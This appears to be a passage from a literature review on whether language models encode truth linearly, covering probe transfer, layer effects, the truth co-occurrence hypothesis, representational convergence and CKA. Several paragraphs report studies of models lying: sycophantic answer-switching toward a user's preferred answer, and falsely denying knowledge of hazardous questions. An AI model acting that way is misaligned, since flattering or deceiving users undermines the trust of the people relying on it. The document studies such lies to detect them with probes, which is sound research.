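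"Orthogonal" overstates how far apart the directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions would be almost exactly at right angles. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. But such a penalty tends to keep one of several interchangeable coordinates and drop the rest, so two probes can read the same information from different coordinates. The failure to transfer is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one measures angles.

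Their single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven specialised ones. This is weak evidence for a universal direction, because simply adding the specialised probes together worked about as well, and such a sum can work even when the tasks share no direction. Suppose the truth of factual answers varies only along a direction u, and the truth of arithmetic answers only along v, at right angles to u. A probe along either direction is useless for the other task, but a probe along u + v works for both, because each kind of answer varies along only one part of it.

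Testing on a kind of material that the probe had no training on avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues' probes pass that test modestly, and Azizian and colleagues' do not. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, add a result for dishonest replies, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model and six datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.732 on the others, and six of the thirty combinations were below 0.5. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Mixing helped with unfamiliar lies, which the u + v construction can't explain, so the datasets must have something in common. (It could be wording as well as dishonesty.)

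### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both sides are partly right. On their view, a network has some directions that track truth in every domain, some in several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions. If the mixture is mostly specific to that domain, the probe will fail on other domains even though a more general direction exists.

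They built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water at sea level)
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half true and half false. The ethical statements came from an existing collection. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. Because each probe was trained on only one type, this is much better evidence of shared structure than the success of a probe trained on several types together. The probes may have detected some quirk common to Gemini's false statements, but that would not explain transfer to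 and from the ethical statements.

Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a user with an impressive biography had stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they labelled true statements as lies.

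Probes trained on the five truth types had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. The expectation-inverted labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth and ignored the prompt would score close to 0 there, and one that tracked honesty in Ying and colleagues' sense would score close to 1. A score near 0.5 means the probes did neither consistently. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

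Training the probe on all the domains together restored high scores on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a domain-general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. This is correct by their definition, since the direction works in every domain. But as they note, the direction could be a sum of several specialised ones. The joint probe also cannot be tracking literal truth, because in the expectation-inverted dataset it has to rank false statements above true ones.

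Sycophantic lying seems to be represented separately partly because of training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter base models, which have not had this later training. In the corresponding chat models, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.59.

### Why the angle between probes can mislead

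Ordinary cosine similarity predicted only part of the variation in transfer between Ying and colleagues' datasets (R² = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect linear prediction). They replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. For probe directions w_A and w_B,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. With this measure, R² rose to 0.98.

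A two-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Let the probes be w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and let the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second, and no covariance. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite, but the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they give similar scores to almost every statement. Language models have many such coordinates. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

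The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the square roots are their standard deviations. That makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. Probe B comes from the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so if probe A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A must also be separating true from false. The measure explains failures of transfer well, but it can't predict them for a new domain without labelled examples, because training probe B requires them.

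*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) works out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores that probe A gives to true and false statements, measured in standard deviations within each class. If the classes are equally large, the scores are normally distributed and the domain is easy to separate, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2) and similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

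where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 0 the AUC is 0.5 and the similarity is 0. At s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71, which is almost a straight line. The relationship breaks down if true and false are hard to separate in the test domain, if the classes are unequal, or if probe B is a difference of means.

The ordinary cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues reported are therefore poor evidence that tasks use different structures. However, their probes also failed to transfer between tasks, and that result does not depend on the choice of similarity measure.

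### Deleting and steering with the directions

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, deleted its direction and trained another on what remained. They first did this with all domains together and extracted five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. After also removing directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on each domain separately. These probes still worked well on their own domain, but their accuracy was close to chance on the others.

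In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. Each new probe still worked almost perfectly on its own type and did no better than guessing on the erased one. On the remaining types, some probes transferred well to certain types and failed on others. This pattern would be hard to explain if truth had only one general direction plus one specific to each domain. They estimate that most of the capacity lies in directions shared by three to six domains. The probes' high scores on their own types are weaker evidence, because with only two labels LEACE needs to remove just one direction.

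The researchers tested the directions' causal effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions widened the gap in favour of the right answer by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. They conclude that general directions may be good for monitoring but that specific ones are better for changing behaviour.

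These effects are small. A change of 0.05 in log-probability makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the changes mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. The comparison also favours the specific directions, many of which came from factual datasets similar to the test. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The experiment shows that a direction which classifies every domain need not be the one the network uses to answer factual questions, though some other general direction could still have that role.

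### The layer matters

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

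The general and polarity-sensitive directions that Bürger and colleagues described account for the change. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%, so someone who studied only that layer would conclude that truth has no general direction. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. The general direction dominated in later layers, and by layer 25 the polarity-sensitive one was hardly noticeable. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane formed by the two directions is a stage in the network's processing.

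Surface wording can produce such a reversal without any representation of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers using only the words and short phrases in Marks and Tegmark's datasets. A classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in a true sentence. Marks and Tegmark's probe did almost as badly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with an accuracy of 0.07, but reached 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. A word-based classifier trained on number comparisons scored only 0.49 on Spanish translations, so vocabulary can't explain Marks and Tegmark's success there.

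Al Zami and colleagues found a similar reversal with lies. In one dataset, a model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had an AUC of 0.109 on these replies at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Most of the lies are denials and most of the honest replies are not, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916. When they compared only replies with identical wording, the layer-40 probe scored 0.779, while the middle 95% of random directions scored up to 0.733. Much of the probe's original score at layer 40 therefore came from the wording.

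Even at a suitable layer, probes can do poorly on harder tasks, either because the information about truth lies along a different direction or because little of it is linear. Poulis and colleagues found the first problem in sentences that state how many of several listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. They found the second problem in equations with three operations, where one of their prompts gave an AUC of only 0.59 even when they trained the probe on the same kind of equation.

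### The prompt and the position matter too

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with prompts that asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the probes from the two versions were almost at right angles in early and middle layers. Probes from differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another, so the difference depended on whether the prompt asked for a judgement. Asking for a judgement also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to facts when the statements stood alone, but had an average AUC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement.

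In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations and gave them to two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the plain statements worked well when the assistant's true or false remark came last, but poorly when small talk followed it. Training on short conversations did not help.

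This failure is weak evidence on whether the truth direction is universal. In these models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so small talk added after the false remark can't change the activations at the end of it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens always read the activations at the last token of the conversation, which in the longer versions came after unrelated material. When they ended every conversation with a fixed request to check it for lies, transfer improved greatly. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending.

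### Statements that are neither true nor false

A universal structure should also account for statements that have no truth value. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of these statements in 16 models. Some contain invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others come from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

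They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true and retrained the probe. They call a representation stable if this changes few of the probe's other classifications. Relabelling the invented statements changed 4.8% of classifications for city locations, 12.2% for medical treatments and 40.6% for word definitions. Relabelling the fictional statements changed about 1% for cities and medicine, and 8 to 9% for definitions.

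Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the training data probably included the fictional places but not the invented ones. In the models' activations, statements with invented names lie close to both true and false statements, whereas fictional ones form a distant cluster. This may be why familiarity matters. A flat boundary can tilt to include a distant cluster without disturbing much else, but it has to cut through the true and false statements to include others that lie among them. The figure for word definitions probably exaggerates the effect, because that dataset has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones. After the relabelling, most of the examples labelled "true" were therefore invented statements.

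The test shows that a direction fitted to true and false statements does not clearly determine where statements that are neither belong. It does not show that the model itself changed, since the activations stay fixed throughout. The distant fictional cluster is also compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that fictional truth shares a direction with other types, because a group of statements can lie far from the rest while the difference between its true and false members points the same way.

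### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict most sharply on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step equations, and at layer 25 it had an average AUC of 0.96 on factual statements. Azizian and colleagues found that probes did not transfer between mathematics and other tasks. The choice of layer can't explain the disagreement, since both groups used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Azizian and colleagues report similar failures at about layer 24, three-quarters of the way through the network. The tasks differ more, because Poulis and colleagues had the model read equations that someone else had written, while Azizian and colleagues had it solve word problems and produce its own answers.

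A model given "37 + 15 = 54" can compute the sum and detect a mismatch. It may detect none when it has just produced the wrong answer itself. A probe can still predict such errors from signs of difficulty, such as large numbers in arithmetic or obscure names in general knowledge, and these signs would vary between tasks. No study has isolated this explanation, but it fits Lu's finding that directions for correctness often follow the model's judgement when that judgement is wrong.

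Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found a similar division in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. For each of four benchmarks, they computed a direction as the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. The directions from three tests of knowledge agreed with one another and behaved like a readout of the answer the model was about to choose. The direction from TruthfulQA was nearly orthogonal to them. It worked almost as well without the questions and transferred to plain true and false statements. So TruthfulQA seems to measure something close to the truth of a sentence, while the knowledge tests measure the model's choice of answer. This may also be why Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did so badly on other question sets.

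The training mixture accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh, while Liu and colleagues trained on 41 and tested on new tasks. Liu and colleagues also supplied the answers, so either difference may explain their more favourable result.

No single fixed direction represents truth for every task, layer and format. A weaker claim, that some direction separates true from false in every dataset used for training, is probably true for many collections of datasets, but it is not very informative because a sum of unrelated directions would satisfy it. There is good evidence for a shared direction when a model reads complete statements that it can assess. From roughly the middle layers onwards, and at a position close to the statement, this direction separates true from false across many topics, affirmative and negated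 sentences, and several types of truth, though each domain also has directions of its own. The shared direction generalizes less reliably to the correctness of a model's own answers, to tasks that need several steps, and to lies told to please a user.

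## Why separately trained networks might share a truth structure

Even if one network has a truth direction that works across many topics, a second network, which another company trained from a different random starting point, need not have a similar structure. The argument for expecting one has three premises:

1. Networks learn from overlapping data.
2. Those data reward a network for tracking whether statements are true.
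3. Training pushes networks with similar data and goals towards similar solutions.

If all three hold, the networks' truth structures should agree.

Few dispute that the models' training data overlaps. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the developers of the GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The GPT, Llama and PaLM developers also used Wikipedia and collections of books. The other two premises need more argument.

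### Why text might reward tracking truth

Recognizing that a statement is false may help a language model predict the next token, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes this explanation and calls it the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a network that registers the first falsehood can better predict the second.

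To check this against real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.090% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weaker support than it looks, because in labelling schemes of this type, "certainly false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened. "The army did not retreat" gets the label even if it is an accurate report. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not whether false statements do.

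### A one-layer network that learns to track truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial dataset in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In one example, the tokens are "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. True and false examples do not differ in style or vocabulary.

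A network that has memorised the facts can predict the second attribute better if it also registers whether the first was correct. When there are many possible attributes, the saving per prediction approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit if half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. A network therefore gains little from tracking truth when falsehoods are rare.

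The simplest version of the network has one attention block and no feedforward block. Attention gives equal weight to every token so far, and training adjusts only a matrix W, which determines what attention adds to the residual stream for each token. A normalisation step then divides the activation by its length. (The length of an activation is also called its norm.)

W first learns to recall facts: when the network reads "capital of France", it adds a prediction of "Paris". Further terms appear later in training, until W has roughly the form

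W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y).

Here e(x) and e(y) are the input vectors for a subject x and an attribute y, u(y) is the output vector that predicts y, g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The four coefficients are positive. Reading "capital of France" subtracts the input vector for that subject and adds the output vector for "Paris". Reading "Paris" adds the input vector for "capital of France" and subtracts the output vector for "Paris". These contributions partly or wholly cancel in a true pair. In a false pair, such as "capital of France" and "Rome", the four vectors are all different, so nothing cancels and the activation is longer.

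Suppose all four coefficients equal 1 and the terms that depend only on position cancel out. The activation at the attribute is then the sum of the attribute's input vector, a marker for the token's position, and half the sum of the contributions above (half, because attention averages over two tokens). All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The squared length of the activation is 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. Normalisation therefore changes the position marker's coordinate from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

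Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear probe at the attribute can separate true from false without the normalisation step. For example, France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false. Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute, so the two true activations add up to the same total as the two false ones. A linear probe's scores for the true and false pairs must also have equal totals, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. Normalisation removes this constraint because it divides each activation by its length, which depends on how subject and attribute combine.

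The difference in length also improves the network's predictions. Normalisation scales up the shorter activations, which makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair. After a false pair, the prediction is more spread out, which is appropriate when the second attribute is random.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which every part of the network could change, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Training had two phases. In the first, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of examples and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 whether the first pair was true or false. In the second, a linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. As in the simpler version, the probe worked only on activations after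 normalisation. Making falsehoods rarer delayed the second phase, but it still occurred at ρ = 0.999. It never occurred when there were no falsehoods, probably because attention learned to ignore the first pair.

### How much of this appears in real models

Next, they trained small transformers with feedforward blocks on English sentences from CounterFact, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The same two phases appeared, so the effect doesn't depend on an artificial vocabulary, but the researchers had again built the co-occurrence into the data. They also trained on one type of fact at a time, such as where people work, so the experiment can't explain why a truth direction would carry over from one topic to another.

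One experiment tested whether false context affects later predictions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model completed a sentence about which language someone speaks. Its probability for the right answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the difference-of-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the drop after false sentences would also occur if the model only detected that those sentences were surprising.

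The most direct comparison uses training checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the model groups of four statements in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false context than after true context (the entropy gap), and how well a linear probe could tell the two contexts apart.

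| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The separation improves alongside memorisation, with no abrupt second phase. The researchers suggest this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. They also found no evidence in Pythia that normalisation creates the separation, which instead builds up gradually over many layers. They present the one-layer network's mechanism as one possibility and expect large models to have others. Their work makes it plausible that tracking truth helps a model predict text, but how large networks track it remains an open question.

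Networks trained on the same data with the same goal can still learn different circuits. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a three-layer version from five random starting points, four of the networks computed whether the first pair was true at its attribute and copied the result to the next token. In other runs with extra layers, the second subject attended directly to the first pair, as in the one-layer network.

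### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data converge on similar solutions. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are the shadows in this analogy, and the paper claims that networks trained on either come to represent the world that produced both.

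*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures the similarity of two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and calculating what fraction they share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. But the language–vision score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remainder is noise or real disagreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also disputes part of the trend, arguing that some similarity scores depend on the networks' width and depth.

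Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. Second, if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks may arrive at different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, which should keep large networks from using their extra capacity to build complicated and idiosyncratic solutions.

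These reasons apply to truth only if a good representation has to include it. The first reason gives the most support for this, since knowing whether a claim is true helps with answering questions, summarising and many other tasks. The capacity argument assumes that there is a single best representation, and the simplicity argument assumes that few representations are equally simple.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which they can derive convergence mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and images and text each record every event without losing anything. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. If it succeeds, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is

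⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where f(a) is the network's vector for a, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b close together. Lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so a network trained on images and one trained on text end up with the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. How often colours appear together in images, and how words for them are used in text, both yield roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

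When this argument is applied to truth, its weak point is the assumption of lossless recording. People write false sentences, such as "The Sun is a planet," that correspond to no event. A network trained on text learns how often people make various claims, which reflects the world only as far as the writers are accurate. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not strictly hold when recording is lossy or random.

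### What overlap in data and tasks does

Li and colleagues tested two possible causes of similarity by training pairs of small networks and controlling what each pair shared. They compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, the fitted score rose from 0.80 when their training sets shared no text to 0.87 when the sets were identical. For image classifiers trained on 100 categories, it rose from 0.45 to 0.57.

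Overlap in training data therefore increases similarity, but the language models were already very similar without it. This is expected, because two halves of Shakespeare's works still share an author, vocabulary and style. Networks trained on web pages with no pages in common may likewise agree because the pages resemble one another.

To isolate the effect of the task, Li and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on the same images but varied the labels. When one classifier learned to name shapes and the other digits, the fitted CKA was close to 0. When both learned to name shape, digit and colour together, it was about 0.65. The number of categories also grew from about ten to 800, so the shared task may not explain all of the increase. Still, training on the same data did not guarantee similar representations. Language models all have much the same main task, so there is reason to expect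 more agreement among them. All of these experiments used small networks, and the two networks in each pair had the same architecture.

### An explanation based on linear structure

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a more specific account of what networks converge on. They model a network's activation for an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

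Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, such as being a bridge or a tourist attraction, and it is the same for every network. M contains a particular network's weight for each attribute, ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry, A contains that network's direction for each attribute, and η is noise. Two networks can use entirely different directions and still represent the same inputs as similar, because similarity depends mostly on how many attributes two inputs share.

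They tested this on 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding and vision models with at most 4 billion parameters. They estimated the attributes with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These estimates usually matched better across networks than the original activations did, especially between text and images. Subtracting each network's average activation improved the match for every pair. Representations also matched better for common words than for rare ones, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to 1/√(word frequency), as expected if rare words leave more noise.

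If "true" were one of the attributes in Z, this account would predict a truth direction in every network. But Bangachev and colleagues ran their experiments on captions, images and single words, not on true and false statements. They link the account to truth once, saying that less noise in stronger models would explain Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth directions become clearer with scale. Truth is also hard to treat like other attributes, because Z depends only on the input, and nothing in the sentence "The Sun is a star" settles whether it is true. The network has to judge that from its training data, and its judgment may be wrong.

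### Agreement about objects and agreement about truth

The main objection to this argument is that two networks can represent the same sentences as similar without representing the same sentences as true. Both may represent the Sun as similar to other stars, and place sentences about it near other sentences about astronomy. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" share almost all their attributes, so they may have nearly the same neighbours in both networks. The networks can therefore have a high similarity score even if they differ completely on which of the two sentences is true.

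Networks might agree about which statements are true and still be wrong, because networks that learn from the same text can pick up the same misconceptions. Li and colleagues warn that convergence could lead to consistent errors across models. Philosophical critics make a similar point about the hypothesis in general. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but sees no good reason to say that they reflect an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations.

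A defender can reply that the pressures behind convergence apply to truth value too. If false claims tend to occur together, tracking them helps a network predict text. A falsehood may also conflict with other training data, and a network trained on more data and tasks has more chances to detect the conflict. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* accordingly predicts that false outputs will become rarer with scale, provided the training data are a sufficiently complete and diverse record of the world. It also predicts that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them.

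The reply answers the first part of the objection to some extent, since it explains why networks might agree about truth value as well as about objects. It is less effective against the second part, because the same pressures will lead networks to agree on a mistake if most of the relevant text repeats it and little else contradicts it.

### Widely believed falsehoods

The accounts differ most over popular false claims, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains. In the one-layer network, the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most of the training text presented the claim as true, the network would memorise it and treat the correction as false. Networks trained on similar text would make the same error.

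Under the co-occurrence hypothesis, how a network represents a false claim should also depend on which other claims appear near it. A misconception that otherwise reliable writers repeat would appear among true statements, so networks should represent it much as they represent truths. A conspiracy theory may be just as common, but it tends to appear alongside other falsehoods, so networks could learn to represent it like them.

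The Platonic account implies that larger networks should represent fewer popular falsehoods as true, as long as the data contain enough evidence against them. If similarity comes mainly from overlapping data, the sources of the data matter more than the size of the network. In that case, networks trained on the same web pages should have the same misconceptions, while networks trained on text from different periods or languages may not. Bangachev and colleagues' model implies that networks should represent familiar claims more similarly than obscure ones, because the representations of familiar claims are less noisy. It does not predict whether networks will represent a familiar falsehood as true.

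One could test these predictions with false claims that appear equally often in the training data, some mostly in reliable text and others mostly among other falsehoods. Networks should treat both groups alike if frequency alone matters, but should more often represent the claims from reliable text as true if the surrounding text matters.

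## What centred kernel alignment measures and misses

The most common way to compare separately trained networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Li and colleagues used on their small networks. CKA is good at matching networks by the overall arrangement of their activations. It is less suited to finding out whether they share a truth structure, because truth usually accounts for a small part of that arrangement and CKA gives small parts almost no weight.

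### From coordinates to similarities

Separate networks have no common coordinates, and often differ in how many they have. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* notes, for example, that Gemma-2B has 2,304 and Qwen-1.5B has 1,536.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) measured how similar the inputs were to one another inside each network, and then compared the two sets of similarities. This avoids the problem because the method never compares coordinates.

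Suppose both networks read the same n statements. The activations from the first network form a table X with n rows and p₁ columns, and those from the second form a table Y with n rows and p₂ columns. Subtract each column's average from that column. Then compute

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.

The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's activations for statements i and j. It is positive if the two activations differ from the average in similar directions, and negative if they differ in opposite ones. Both K and L have n rows and n columns, whatever the widths of the networks. Linear CKA treats each as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the lists:

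CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. "Kernel" is the general name for a similarity function like the dot product.

Subtracting the averages matters because activations often share a large constant offset. Without this step, the offset would make every dot product large and positive in both networks, so almost any two networks would look alike. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), which developed the centred version to choose kernels for classifiers, reports that the uncentred score predicted performance poorly.

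Rotating or reflecting all of one network's activations leaves CKA unchanged, because their dot products stay the same. Multiplying them all by one positive number or adding the same vector to each also leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction changes it.

### Canonical correlation and nearest neighbours

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignores stretching as well. It finds the direction in each network whose scores correlate best across the statements, then the next best pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The final score is an average over these correlations or their squares. Kornblith and colleagues show how the two methods are related. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of the two networks (written as patterns across the n statements, each of length 1), and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the amounts of variation they account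 for. Then

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²),

where p₁ is the smaller width. CCA counts every direction equally, while CKA weights each match by the variation in both networks.

Equal weighting fails when activations have more numbers than there are statements, though it might otherwise seem better for finding a small truth signal. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, in this case, any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, including stretching, gives every network the same score. With Vicidomini's 90 sentences and 1,536 numbers per activation, CCA would give a perfect score even to tables of random numbers.

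"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also tests the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The test was whether, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another was at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, and CCA 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how the correlations were averaged. On transformers the gap disappeared, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

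Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic representation hypothesis, depends only on which statements are closest together. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of statement i in the two networks, the score is the average of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

over all statements. For unrelated networks it averages k/(n − 1). Distances don't matter as long as their order stays the same.

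### A worked example with eight statements

Suppose eight statements vary in three ways. Each is about astronomy or geography, concerns something large (a star or continent) or small (a moon or island), and is true or false. Each combination occurs once, so the three features are uncorrelated.

Network A represents the field of study as +10 or −10 and truth as +1 or −1. Over eight statements, the squared values add up to 800 for field of study and 8 for truth, and these sums are the λ values in the formula.

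Suppose network B represents the field in the same way but does not represent truth at all. Then

CKA = (800 × 800) / (√(800² + 8²) × 800) ≈ 0.99995.

Now suppose B represents truth exactly as A does, but its large feature is the size of the thing instead of the field of study. Only truth matches, so

CKA = (8 × 8) / (800² + 8²) = 1/10001.

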